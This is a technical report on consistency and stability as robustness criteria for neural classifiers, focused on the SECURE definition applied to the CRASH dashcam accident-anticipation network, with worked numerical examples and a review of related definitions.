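# Consistency and Stability of Predictions and Latent Representations as Robustness Criteria for Safety-Critical Neural Classifiers

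## What are consistency and stability, and why do they matter for safety?

Accident anticipation means estimating from dashcam video how likely a crash is within the next few seconds. A neural network makes this estimate for each frame, and the system warns the driver when the estimate passes a preset threshold. Researchers mostly judge such networks by how often they are right on recorded test clips. Consistency and stability are two further requirements, and neither depends on whether the network is right. A network is consistent if it stays close to an older, trusted network on the same input. It is stable if a slight change in its input only slightly changes its output and the internal features behind that output.

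*CRASH* (Liao, Sun et al., 2024) introduced a network of the same name that estimates the probability of an accident at every video frame. The network matched or beat the accuracy of earlier models on three dashcam data sets. *SECURE* (Wang, Wang and Lai, 2026) compared the network's outputs on clean and slightly disturbed input and found large differences between the two probability curves, although the traffic was the same. Its noise tests disturbed the features that CRASH computes from each frame rather than the pixels, so the results apply to the later stages of the network and do not show how rain on the lens would affect its predictions.

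### From video frames to a probability

CRASH first uses an object detector, Cascade R-CNN, to pick out up to 19 road users in each frame. An image-recognition network, VGG-16, then turns each cut-out into a vector of 4,096 numbers. VGG-16 also processes the whole frame to produce a scene vector, which covers things the detector does not pick out, such as lane markings and signs. One module re-weights the road users by relating them to earlier frames, so that those most likely to cause a crash get the most weight. Another refines the scene vector by converting it into frequencies, weighting these and converting back. The results go into a two-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps a running summary of the video, called its hidden state, and updates it at each frame. A small final network maps the GRU's output to the accident probability. The module that weights road users also receives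 recent hidden states, so a disturbance in one frame can affect how CRASH handles the next ones.

Newer systems often start from large pretrained video models instead. For example, *Beyond the Beep* (2026) reports that the first version of the BADAS system came from fine-tuning one such model, V-JEPA2, on 40,000 dashcam clips. The concepts below apply to both designs.

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a finite set, here "accident" or "no accident". *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural classifier as a chain of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the one before. The deeper layers gradually transform the input until a simple rule can separate the classes. The latent representation is the vector of internal features from which the last layers compute the prediction. In CRASH,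 Wang and colleagues locate it in the second layer of the GRU.

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With logits of 0.9 for "accident" and 0.4 for "no accident", softmax gives an accident probability of 0.62. The margin is the difference between the logits of the predicted class and the runner-up, here 0.5. A disturbance can change the predicted class only if it closes this gap.

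A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a vector, and we need one to judge whether a change is small. Suppose noise shifts two features by 0.003 and −0.004. The Euclidean norm of this change is 0.005. The Manhattan norm, which adds the absolute values, is 0.007, and the maximum norm, which takes the largest absolute value, is 0.004. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest size of change under consideration. A radius of 0.005 includes this change under the Euclidean norm but excludes it under the Manhattan norm, so a radius is hard to interpret unless the norm is also given.

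Random and worst-case perturbations of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose a layer computes the difference between two logits from 4,096 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and every feature moves by 0.01. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel and the difference typically changes by about 0.03. If every feature moves in the direction that raises the difference, the contributions add up to about 2.05. Starting from an accident probability of 0.38, the random noise changes the probability by less than one percentage point, while the worst case raises it to 0.82. Real networks are not this regular, but the example shows why a network can pass a test with random noise even though a perturbation of similar size would change its prediction. Such perturbations can also occur without an attacker. Huang and colleagues point out that changes to camera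 images equivalent to resizing, cropping or different lighting can cause misclassification.

Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Huang and colleagues instead examine individual decisions, asking whether the label stays the same throughout a region around a given image. High clean accuracy does not guarantee this for the particular image a car's camera captures.

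### How researchers score a warning

The Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD), a common benchmark, has 1,750 five-second clips. According to *NSF-HRPT* (2026), 620 of them contain an accident, which always occurs in the last ten frames (the final half-second).

Average precision (AP) measures how well a model distinguishes accident clips from harmless ones. Suppose that at some threshold a model raises the alarm on 80 of 100 accident clips and on 40 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of accidents it caught, is 80%, and its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, is 67%. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall across all thresholds gives a curve, and AP is the area under it. Liao and colleagues count by clip, whereas Bao, Yu and Kong (2020), in *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational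 Learning*, count by frame and treat every frame of an accident clip as positive.

Mean time-to-accident (mTTA) measures how early a model warns of a crash. In a single clip, the time-to-accident runs from the first frame where the probability exceeds the threshold to the crash, and mTTA averages this over clips and thresholds. Bao, Yu and Kong warn that a model with many false positives can reach a very high time-to-accident while its AP stays low. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, add that an alarm triggered by something unrelated still counts as a success if a crash follows. They count only alarms raised after the moment at which human annotators marked the first sign of danger. Under that rule, even a perfect model could average no more than 1.86 seconds on one data set and 1.66 on another. Values of three seconds or more,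 which are common on DAD, therefore probably reflect a good deal of luck.

Both figures also average over many clips, so they can hide what happens in a single one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CRASH's AP on DAD fell from 67.2% to 63.4% under the stronger of two levels of input noise, but some of the individual curves could have shifted much more than that drop suggests.

### The four properties

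Wang and colleagues apply consistency and stability to both the prediction and the latent representation, which makes four properties. Their reference model is a frozen copy of the trained CRASH, and the new network is a version of CRASH that they train further. The numbers and limits below are invented.

Prediction consistency limits the gap between the new network's prediction and the reference model's. If the reference model gives an accident probability of 0.62 for a frame and the new network gives 0.60, the gap is 0.02, which is within a limit of 0.05.

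Now suppose we add noise within the permitted radius to the frame, and the new network's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.41. Prediction stability limits how much the probability can change under such noise. If the limit is again 0.05, this drop exceeds it. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the network also no longer triggers the warning. Stability compares the new network's outputs on the clean and noisy frames, without using the reference model.

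The other two properties concern the latent representation, which this example simplifies to two numbers. The reference model's features for the frame are (0.8, 0.3) and the new network's are (0.7, 0.3), a Euclidean distance of 0.1, so latent consistency holds with a limit of 0.2. If noise then changes the new network's features from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.9), a distance of about 0.85, latent stability fails with the same limit.

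That last case can go unnoticed at the output. If the final layer just added the two features, the sum would be 1.0 before and after the noise, and the prediction would not change. In a recurrent network, the changed features may still cause errors later, because the network uses its hidden state to process the next frame. Wang and colleagues give a similar reason for requiring the latent properties, which is that small input noise can grow into widely different internal features.

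Stability is easy to achieve and has little value on its own. A network that outputs 0.1 for every frame is perfectly stable but never raises a warning. Requiring consistency with a competent reference model rules out such a network, though it also pushes the new network to repeat the reference model's errors.

### A note on vocabulary

In work on language models, "consistency" often means what this report calls stability. For example, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to remain stable across clean and perturbed versions of an input. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) includes a method that combines the two ideas. When misleading text surrounds a prompt, the method trains the model towards the answer its initial weights gave to the clean prompt. The target answer comes from an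 earlier copy of the model, as in consistency, but the input is altered, as in stability.

Both terms are also used to describe predictions over time. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) measures "temporal consistency" by the flip-rate, the share of steps between successive frames at which the predicted label changes. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, use "temporal stability" to mean that a patient's risk score does not jump around from one moment to the next. But successive frames or measurements carry new information, so a good risk score should sometimes jump. This report uses "flicker" for unwanted jumps over time.

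In this report, consistency means closeness to the reference model on the same input, and stability means limited movement when the input changes within the perturbation radius. This use of stability agrees with a draft ISO/IEC standard, DIS 24029-3, which defines it as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations of the input, though the limits used here are looser because they allow some movement. ISO/IEC (2023) also list a stability property in 24029-2, the standard on formal methods for assessing neural network robustness.

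The term "robustness" needs the same care. Liao and colleagues call CRASH robust because it keeps most of its accuracy when video frames are missing or training data are scarce. Wang and colleagues find it fragile under added noise, which is a different test, so both findings can be true.

### Why accuracy is not enough

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, or severely damage equipment or the environment. This review of certification methods excludes papers that report better performance, such as higher accuracy, but no safety guarantee.

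The usual scores can miss a failure that any driver would notice. Suppose that in one clip the accident probability crosses the threshold three seconds before the crash, falls back after a few frames and crosses again 0.4 seconds before impact. Karim, Li and Qin (2021), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, and Liao and colleagues measure warning time from the first crossing. The clip therefore counts as a correct prediction with three seconds of warning, even though the driver heard only a short beep, then silence, then a second beep too late to act on.

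*Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three risk curves that have the same time-to-accident and almost the same AUC, a measure of how reliably dangerous moments score higher than harmless ones. One curve raises false alarms early in the clip, another barely rises as the crash approaches, and only the third behaves as a driver would want.

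Keoliya and colleagues tested models that predict dangerously low blood sugar. A random forest (a classical method that combines many decision trees) and the language model Qwen3-32B had nearly equal AUC, 0.776 and 0.773, but the average rate at which the risk score changed between nearby moments was about 0.009 for the random forest and 11.7 for the language model. The AUC did not reflect this difference in steadiness. However, the random forest was well ahead on another accuracy measure that is better suited to rare events.

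Clinicians who face such swings develop alarm fatigue and lose trust in the system. Zhao and colleagues consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable for drivers. Instability is one likely source of flicker. Sensor noise differs from frame to frame, and when the probability is near the threshold, a small change is enough to switch the alarm on or off.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how dangerous unsteady output can be. A test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". At each change, the software dropped the history of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. The car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds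 before impact, but the system recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when little more than 20 metres remained. The car was then travelling at 43 mph and needed about 27 metres to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s².

The changing labels were one cause among several. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Once the system detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as designed. Uber's unit told the investigators that it had added this delay because of concerns about false alarms. The labels changed while the scene was changing, so this is a case of flicker and not a test of stability in the strict sense.

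## How are the four properties defined formally?

Wang and colleagues write the four properties as four inequalities, each of which sets an upper limit on a distance.

### The SECURE definition

The input x consists of the features that CRASH computes from each frame of a clip. The new network turns x into a prediction f(x) and a latent representation h(x). The frozen reference model gives f₀(x) and h₀(x) for the same clip. A perturbation δ is a set of small changes to the numbers in x, and ‖δ‖ is its size under some norm. D is the distance between two predictions, and D′ is the distance between two latent representations.

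| Property | Inequality | Name in SECURE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction consistency | D(f(x), f₀(x)) ≤ γ₁ | Consistency in Prediction Space |
| Prediction stability | D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ γ₂ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Stability in Prediction Dynamics |
| Latent consistency | D′(h(x), h₀(x)) ≤ β₁ | Consistency in Latent Manifold |
| Latent stability | D′(h(x), h(x + δ)) ≤ β₂ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Stability in Latent Dynamics |

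A network is (γ₁, γ₂, β₁, β₂, ε)-SECURE if all four inequalities hold for every input x. Neither stability inequality compares one frame with the next, despite the word "dynamics", so a network can satisfy both and still fluctuate from frame to frame. The reference f₀ is the trained CRASH, although Wang and colleagues also describe it as a theoretical optimum.

Smaller limits γ₁, γ₂, β₁ and β₂ are stricter. At γ₁ = 0 the new network must reproduce CRASH's predictions exactly, and at γ₂ = 0 no permitted perturbation may change the prediction. A larger radius ε, by contrast, is stricter because it permits more perturbations, and at ε = 0 every network is stable.

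The definition excludes no network if its limits are too large. Wang and colleagues measure both distances with mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between two sets of numbers. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this error can never exceed 1, and every network satisfies the prediction inequalities when γ₁ = γ₂ = 1. The numbers in a GRU's hidden state lie between −1 and 1, so setting β₁ = β₂ = 4 likewise excludes nothing. CRASH itself meets both consistency inequalities, since its distance from itself is zero. Whether a network counts as SECURE therefore depends on the chosen limits, but Wang and colleagues give no values for the four limits, only a radius of 0.01 for the attack they use.

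### Why the numbers need a distance, a layer and a norm

The examples in the previous section applied a limit of 0.05 to the gap between two probabilities. The equivalent limit on mean squared error is 0.0025. A limit of 0.05 on mean squared error would allow a gap of about 0.22.

It also matters whether D applies to each frame separately or averages over the clip, which the definition does not specify. A clip in the DAD data set has 100 frames. If the prediction is off by 0.05 in every frame, the mean squared error over the clip is 0.0025. The error is the same if the prediction is off by 0.5 in one frame and exact in the other 99, although that jump could easily set off or cancel an alarm.

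How strict the latent limits are depends on the layer and its scale. If a layer feeds directly into a linear one, multiplying all its features by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but increases the latent mean squared error by a factor of 100. A limit of 0.01 might therefore be loose for one network and impossible to meet for another that makes identical predictions. The inequalities don't specify a layer, and Wang and colleagues identify the second GRU layer only when they describe their tests.

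The norm has an even larger effect. A 100-frame clip in CRASH, with up to 20 feature vectors per frame, contains about 8.2 million numbers. Under the maximum norm, a radius of 0.01 lets each number change by 0.01. Changing them all by that amount gives a Euclidean norm of about 28.6, so a Euclidean radius of 0.01 is almost 3,000 times tighter. Wang and colleagues do not state which norm they use.

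The test noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 per number, so it falls far outside a radius of 0.01 under either norm. A network could satisfy the definition at that radius and still do badly in the noise tests. The reverse is also possible, because random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction.

### A network that meets three inequalities and fails the fourth

Suppose the latent representation has two features. The last layer computes the logit for "accident" by subtracting the second feature from the first and multiplying the result by 20. The logit for "no accident" is always zero. We set both prediction limits to 0.0025 and both latent limits to 0.001.

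For one frame, the reference model's features are (0.52, 0.50), which give a logit of 0.4 and an accident probability of 0.599. The new network's features are (0.53, 0.50), which give a logit of 0.6 and a probability of 0.646. The squared gap between the probabilities is 0.0022, so prediction consistency holds. The latent mean squared error is 0.00005, so latent consistency holds too.

Suppose permitted noise can move each of the new network's features by up to 0.03. The latent mean squared error is then at most 0.0009, which satisfies latent stability. But one noise pattern within the radius moves the features to (0.50, 0.53), which lowers the logit from 0.6 to −0.6 and the probability from 0.646 to 0.354. The squared difference between the two probabilities is 0.085, or 34 times the limit, so prediction stability fails.

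The direction of the change caused the failure. If the noise had raised both features by 0.03, the latent distance would have been the same, but the probability would not have changed. To keep the probability within 0.05 of its original value under noise in the harmful direction, β₂ would have to be about 0.00003 for this frame. This value depends on the weights of the last layer, so choosing a sensible latent limit requires examining those weights.

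### From attention weights to readable concepts

The definition grew out of research on explanations. Many language models use attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight and passes a weighted sum of the word representations to the final layers. People often read the weights as an explanation of which words mattered. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, showed that replacing words with synonyms can change both the weights and the prediction. In a one-line film review, replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" changed a standard attention model's prediction from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive.

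SEAT stands for "Stable and Explainable Attention". It replaces the original attention vector with a new one that must meet three conditions:

- **Closeness of prediction:** the prediction made with the new vector stays within a distance γ of the prediction made with the original.
- **Similarity of explanation:** the most important words in the two vectors overlap by at least a share β.
- **Stability:** adding any change of size R or less to the new attention vector moves the prediction by at most α.

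The overlap in the second condition, called top-k overlap, is the number of positions that are among the k largest entries in both vectors, divided by k. For example, with k = 3, the largest weights in (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05) are at positions 1, 2 and 3, and those in (0.35, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05) are at positions 1, 3 and 4. The vectors share positions 1 and 3, so the overlap is two thirds.

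Top-k overlap compares only which positions hold the k largest entries, so it misses many differences that a distance would capture. It ignores the order of those entries, although Hu and colleagues write that β = 1 preserves it. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) have a top-2 overlap of 1 even though the leading word has changed. The overlap also ignores the size of the weights. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049), which rank the entries identically but can lead to very different predictions. But when two entries are almost equal, a tiny change can swap them and lower the overlap sharply.

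SEAT's stability condition perturbs the attention vector itself. Hu and colleagues chose this because the many sources of instability, including random seeds in training and changes to words or their numerical representations, all alter that vector. They argue that a model that tolerates changes to the vector will therefore tolerate the sources too. This does not quite follow, because replacing a word also changes its representation, which the condition holds fixed, and may shift the attention weights by more than R.

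Setting γ = 0 does not always make the new attention vector equal to the original, contrary to what Hu and colleagues state. If two words have the same representation, moving weight from one to the other changes the attention vector but not the prediction. This is why a separate condition on the internal vectors is needed.

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) moved the perturbation to the input. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to weigh them. Whenever the input changes by at most R, the paper's definition requires the top-k overlap between the old and new attention vectors to stay above β and the distance between the old and new predictions to stay below γ. Both conditions compare the network with itself, so the definition no longer needs a reference model.

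For the predictions, Hu and colleagues use Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For an order α greater than 1, it divides the first distribution's probability for each class by the second's, raises this ratio to the power α, and averages the results weighted by the second distribution's probabilities. The divergence is the logarithm of this average, divided by α − 1. It is more sensitive than mean squared error to changes in small probabilities. For example, a drop in accident probability from 0.55 to 0.50 and a drop from 0.06 to 0.01 have the same squared difference, 0.0025, but their Rényi divergences at order 2 are about 0.010 and 0.225. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a small enough divergence guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, a theorem that the next section examines.

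The four-part form appeared in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2024). A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on human-readable concepts, such as "surgery" or "a hospital gown", then predicts the class from those scores alone. Lai and colleagues require the new concept scores and predictions to be stable and to be close to the original model's.

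Like SEAT, however, their conditions perturb the internal vector, so whether the top concepts stay on top depends only on the gaps between the scores. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the leading concept stays first as long as every score moves by less than 0.5. This holds even if the network is very sensitive to small changes in the image, because the formula keeps the image fixed.

Their shorthand also makes a model look better than it is. It gives a single α for both prediction conditions, the smaller of the two limits, so a model with limits of 0.05 for closeness and 0.20 for stability would be labeled α = 0.05. SECURE avoids this by listing all four limits separately.

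### From concepts to raw features

In *DRIVE*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024) combined the four-part form with a perturbed input. Their network predicts a steering angle and the distance ahead from driving video. It first scores each frame by its similarity to short descriptions of driving scenes, and these scores serve as the explanation. The two consistency conditions compare the scores and the outputs with those of the original model, and the two stability conditions limit how much each can change when the input changes.

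The inequalities in DRIVE do not fully match the rest of the paper. They use a "probabilistic divergence" between outputs, but a steering angle is a single number, not a probability distribution. They also omit top-k overlap, which appears in the verbal description, the training loss and the evaluation. To check whether a network satisfies the definition, a reader would first have to decide what to measure.

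Earlier in 2024, Lai, Feng and colleagues had already used raw internal features instead of readable concepts in *FTS*. They tested TimeSieve, a forecasting network, on exchange rates and found that retraining it with a different random seed could change its results by up to 50%. One of their three conditions limits how much the filtered internal signal may change. They call it "similarity", but it is a stability condition in this report's terms because it compares the network with a perturbed version of itself. Their formulas add the perturbation to the network's parameters, although in the text they also claim robustness to changes in the input.

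Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, returned to concepts and the two-condition form. Their network classifies medical images, including retinal scans. The conditions require the top concepts and the prediction to be stable under permitted changes to the numerical representations of the image patches, not directly to the pixels. Because the network bases its diagnosis on other image features as well as the concept scores, stable concepts cannot guarantee a stable diagnosis, and the prediction needs its own condition.

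SECURE keeps the structure of DRIVE but replaces the concept scores with the GRU's hidden state. The table lists the versions in order of appearance.

| Version | Conditions | Internal vector | What the perturbation changes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, Hu and colleagues | Both consistency conditions, prediction stability | Attention weights on words | The attention weights | Three-part definition |
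| Faithful Vision Transformers, Hu and colleagues | Both stability conditions | Attention weights on image patches | The input | Perturbed input, Rényi divergence, no reference model |
| Faithful concepts, Lai and colleagues | All four | Concept scores | The concept scores | Four-part form, readable concepts |
| FTS, Lai and colleagues | Prediction consistency, both stability conditions | Filtered signal in a forecasting network | The network's parameters | Raw internal features |
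| DRIVE, Lai and colleagues | All four | Scores for driving scenes | The input | Four-part form with perturbed input, regression |
| Graph version, Hu and colleagues | All four | Attention weights on neighbouring nodes | The attention weights | Networks that classify nodes in a graph |
| Stable Vision Concept Transformers, Hu and colleagues | Both stability conditions | Medical concept scores | Representations of image patches | Medical images |
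| SECURE, Wang and colleagues | All four | GRU hidden state | Features of video frames | Accident probability, mean squared error throughout |

Every paper in the table has Lijie Hu or Songning Lai as a co-author. The repeated use of the form therefore shows how one group of collaborators developed an idea, and is weak evidence that the wider field has accepted it.

Mean squared error on raw features is easy to compute and works for any network, whereas comparing concepts requires a list of suitable descriptions. But a person can judge whether it matters that "surgery" has dropped out of the top concepts for a picture of an operating room, which nobody can do for a change in the 200th number in a hidden state. Mean squared error also gives every feature equal weight, including features that the last layer hardly uses. Wang and colleagues argue that latent consistency makes the network capture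 the right cues, such as patterns of motion, but this is true only to the extent that CRASH's own features capture them.

### For which inputs must the limits hold?

Prediction stability has a longer history outside this group. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) calls the same inequality standard robustness, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) defines it in nearly the same way. Both papers also define a stricter property, Lipschitz robustness, in which the output may change by at most a constant L times the size of the input change. Prediction stability, by contrast, allows even a minute perturbation to change the output by as much as γ₂.

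Both works define standard robustness for one input at a time. SECURE requires it for every input in a set that Wang and colleagues do not describe further. If the set contains all possible feature sequences, most of them do not correspond to any video a camera could record.

Class labels could not meet such a requirement. The label switches somewhere between any accident clip and any harmless clip, and a tiny perturbation can change the class of inputs right next to that point. Limiting the change in probability instead avoids this problem, because the probability can cross 0.5 in small steps.

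The demand still limits how close two inputs with very different probabilities can be. Suppose the probability may change by at most 0.05 within a radius ε, and that one input has a probability of 0.05 and another 0.95. Covering the difference of 0.90 along a straight line between them takes at least 18 steps of length ε or less, so the inputs must be more than 17ε apart. This argument requires the limit to hold at the artificial inputs along the line as well.

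Testing cannot establish a property for infinitely many inputs, so researchers often check it only on a finite list of them. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes checking a drone controller only at each training point because of the limits of the verification software, Marabou. Certificates usually have the same scope. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial, defines a classifier as certifiable if a program can take a given input and return a radius greater than zero within which the label cannot change. Each such result covers infinitely many perturbations of one input, but gives no guarantee for inputs outside that radius.

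A statement about a share of inputs can extend to new clips if they come from the same source as the tested ones. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a version for random pairs, in which the Lipschitz limit must hold with at least a set probability when the two inputs drawn are close together. Whether a network meets this requirement depends on how we draw the inputs, and a network that meets it can still fail in rare cases. If 1,000 randomly drawn clips show no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

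The perturbations need a quantifier as well. Casadio and colleagues distinguish three measures:

- the share of inputs at which the limit holds for every perturbation within the radius
- the share at which an attack, in their case PGD, finds no violation
- the average share of random perturbations that respect the limit.

Testing only random perturbations can greatly overstate robustness. In the paper's experiments, random perturbations gave a standard robustness score of 100%. When Marabou checked every perturbation on a set of small clothing images, standard robustness held for only 0.5% of the images with an ordinary network and 65.8% with a network trained for that property.

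Wang and colleagues' definition covers the worst case over all inputs and all perturbations within the radius, but their training objective minimises the expected distance over inputs and perturbations. In practice, they search for harmful perturbations during training, which brings the treatment of perturbations closer to the worst case, but they still average over inputs.

The average squared change can be small even when the definition is not met. Suppose the worst permitted perturbation changes the probability by 0.01 in 999 clips and by 0.60 in one. The average squared change is 0.00046, less than a fifth of our limit of 0.0025. But the squared change in the one clip is 0.36, which is 144 times the limit, and the definition requires every input to stay within it. From the average alone, we could conclude only that at most about 18% of the clips exceed the limit, since a larger share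 would have made the average higher.

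## What do these bounds guarantee about the final decision?

The four limits restrict distances between numbers the driver never sees, but the driver notices only whether and when the alarm sounds. To find out what the limits guarantee about the alarm, we can follow a disturbance from the latent representation to the logits, then to the probabilities, and finally to the alarm.

### From features to logits

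Suppose the last layer is linear. It computes the logit of each class by multiplying every feature by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. Let w₁ be the weights of the predicted class, w₂ the weights of another class, and m the gap between their logits. If a disturbance shifts the features by a vector η, the gap changes by the dot product of w₁ − w₂ and η, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The constants cancel out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two Euclidean norms. The predicted class therefore stays ahead of the other one as long as

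‖η‖ < m / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) uses the same ratio to measure the distance from the features to the boundary between two classes.

If the weight difference is (1, −1, 0, …) and the margin is 1, we divide the margin by the norm of the weight difference, √2, and find that the decision does not change under any shift shorter than about 0.71. This limit is exact, because the shift (−0.5, 0.5, 0, …) has a length of about 0.71 and makes the two logits equal. For shifts measured in the maximum norm, we divide by the Manhattan norm of the weight difference instead, which gives a limit of 0.5. For shifts measured in the Manhattan norm, we divide by the maximum norm, which gives 1.

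With more than two classes, the runner-up is not always the class that needs the smallest shift to draw level with the predicted class. Suppose the runner-up trails by 1 and a third class trails by 1.2, but the third class's weight vector is at distance 3 from that of the predicted class. A shift of 1.2 / 3 = 0.4 is then enough to bring the third class level. We have to compute this ratio for every other class and take the smallest, unless all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart.

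CRASH needs one more step, because a small network with several layers sits between the GRU's hidden state and the accident probability. The ratio applies to the features that enter the last layer. If an earlier layer can triple the length of a shift, the tolerance at the hidden state drops from 0.71 to about 0.24.

### What a latent limit permits

Wang and colleagues limit the mean squared error. A mean squared error of β over d features corresponds to a Euclidean shift of √(dβ). With 512 features and an error of 0.001, the shift is 0.72, just enough to change the decision in our example. A limit of 0.00097 would protect this input, but an input with a tenth of the margin would need a limit a hundred times smaller. Since margins can be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed limit above zero protects every possible decision.

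The average also allows the whole shift to fall on a single feature, possibly the one with the largest weight. If the error is also averaged over a 100-frame clip, the same 0.001 allows a shift of 7.2 in one frame, provided the features do not change in the other frames.

The previous section showed that multiplying the features by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. This rescaling increases the tolerance from 0.71 to 7.1, but it also increases the shift that a given disturbance causes tenfold, so the ratio of the two stays the same. A shift of 0.3 in the original network and the corresponding shift of 3 in the rescaled one both use up 42% of the tolerance. This percentage is therefore more meaningful to report than the raw latent distance.

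A large latent shift can leave the decision unchanged. In our example, the shift (5, 5, 0, …) is ten times as long as the tolerance, yet the gap between the logits stays at exactly 1 because the last layer uses only the difference between the first two features. With two classes and 512 features, only one direction in the latent space affects the gap, and shifts along the 511 directions at right angles to it leave the gap unchanged. Exceeding a latent limit is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the current decision is unsafe. In CRASH, however, the shift can still affect later frames.

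### From probabilities to the alarm

With two classes, the softmax probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in the logit gap. In our example, a latent shift of 0.1 changes the gap by at most 0.14 and the probability by at most 0.035. Latent stability therefore implies some prediction stability when we know the weights after the latent layer.

The probability is much less sensitive to the logit gap near 0 and 1. If the gap falls from 6 to 4, the probability drops from 0.998 to 0.982. A network can therefore satisfy a strict limit on probability changes even when a disturbance removes a third of its logit gap.

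The margin can be a misleading measure of the alarm's stability when the alarm threshold is not 0.5. Suppose the alarm sounds above 0.8, which corresponds to a logit gap of 1.39, and a frame has an accident probability of 0.75, or a gap of 1.10. If the weight difference has length 1.41, changing the predicted class from "accident" would take a latent shift of 0.78. But the frame's logit gap is only 0.29 below the alarm threshold, so a shift of 0.20 can set off the alarm.

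Wang and colleagues count warning time from the first frame above the threshold, so a small change in probability can change the warning time a lot. Suppose the probability in a DAD clip stays at 0.49 from frame 30 and passes 0.5 only at frame 80, half a second before the accident begins. Noise that raises every probability by 0.02 moves the first crossing to frame 30, three seconds before the accident. The resulting mean squared error is 0.0004, less than a sixth of the limit of 0.0025 used earlier. In another clip, where the probability peaks at 0.51, noise that lowers it by 0.02 removes the warning altogether.

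Limiting how much noise can change each frame's probability does guarantee a range for when the first alarm occurs. If no frame's probability can move by more than 0.05 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the first alarm under noise comes no earlier than the first frame whose clean probability exceeds 0.45, and no later than the first whose clean probability exceeds 0.55. The guarantee is useful if the clean probability rises steeply between these two values, but nearly worthless if the rise takes many frames.

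A limit on the clip average is much weaker, because a limit of 0.0025 still permits the single-frame jump of 0.5 described earlier. To ensure that no frame moves by more than 0.05, the limit on the clip average would have to be 0.000025.

Some systems also vary the threshold. *Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision* (2025) describes CAMERA, an accident anticipation system that adjusts its threshold according to the complexity of the scene and the spread of the driver's gaze. A disturbance could then move the probability and the threshold in opposite directions. If the probability can move by 0.05 and the threshold by 0.03, the decision is guaranteed not to change only for frames whose probability is more than 0.08 from the threshold.

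### Adding the reference model

Together, the two prediction properties limit how far the new network's output under noise can be from the reference model's output on the clean frame. If consistency allows a gap of 0.05 in each frame and stability allows a movement of 0.05, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.10. Wherever the reference model's clean probability is more than 0.10 from the threshold, the new network makes the same alarm decision under any permitted perturbation. The limits must be added as distances, not as squared errors. Each limit of 0.05 corresponds to a squared error of 0.0025, but the combined limit of 0.10 corresponds to 0.01, twice the sum of the two squared errors.

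Latent consistency is less informative about whether the two networks agree. Wang and colleagues continue to train the new network, so its weights after the latent layer may differ from the reference model's, and the same features can then lead to different logits. The earlier formula applies here only if the later layers are frozen at the reference model's values.

Agreement with the reference model is also no proof of being right, a problem that the next section takes up.

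### The Rényi condition

For classifiers with many classes, Hu and colleagues state a condition in their vision transformer paper under which the top class cannot change. It uses the Rényi divergence of order α between the class probabilities on the clean and perturbed inputs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the largest and second-largest probabilities on the clean input. According to the theorem, the top class stays the same if the divergence is at most

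−log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M)

where M = (½p₁^(1−α) + ½p₂^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)), a kind of average of the two probabilities. For α = 2 it is the harmonic mean, 2/(1/p₁ + 1/p₂).

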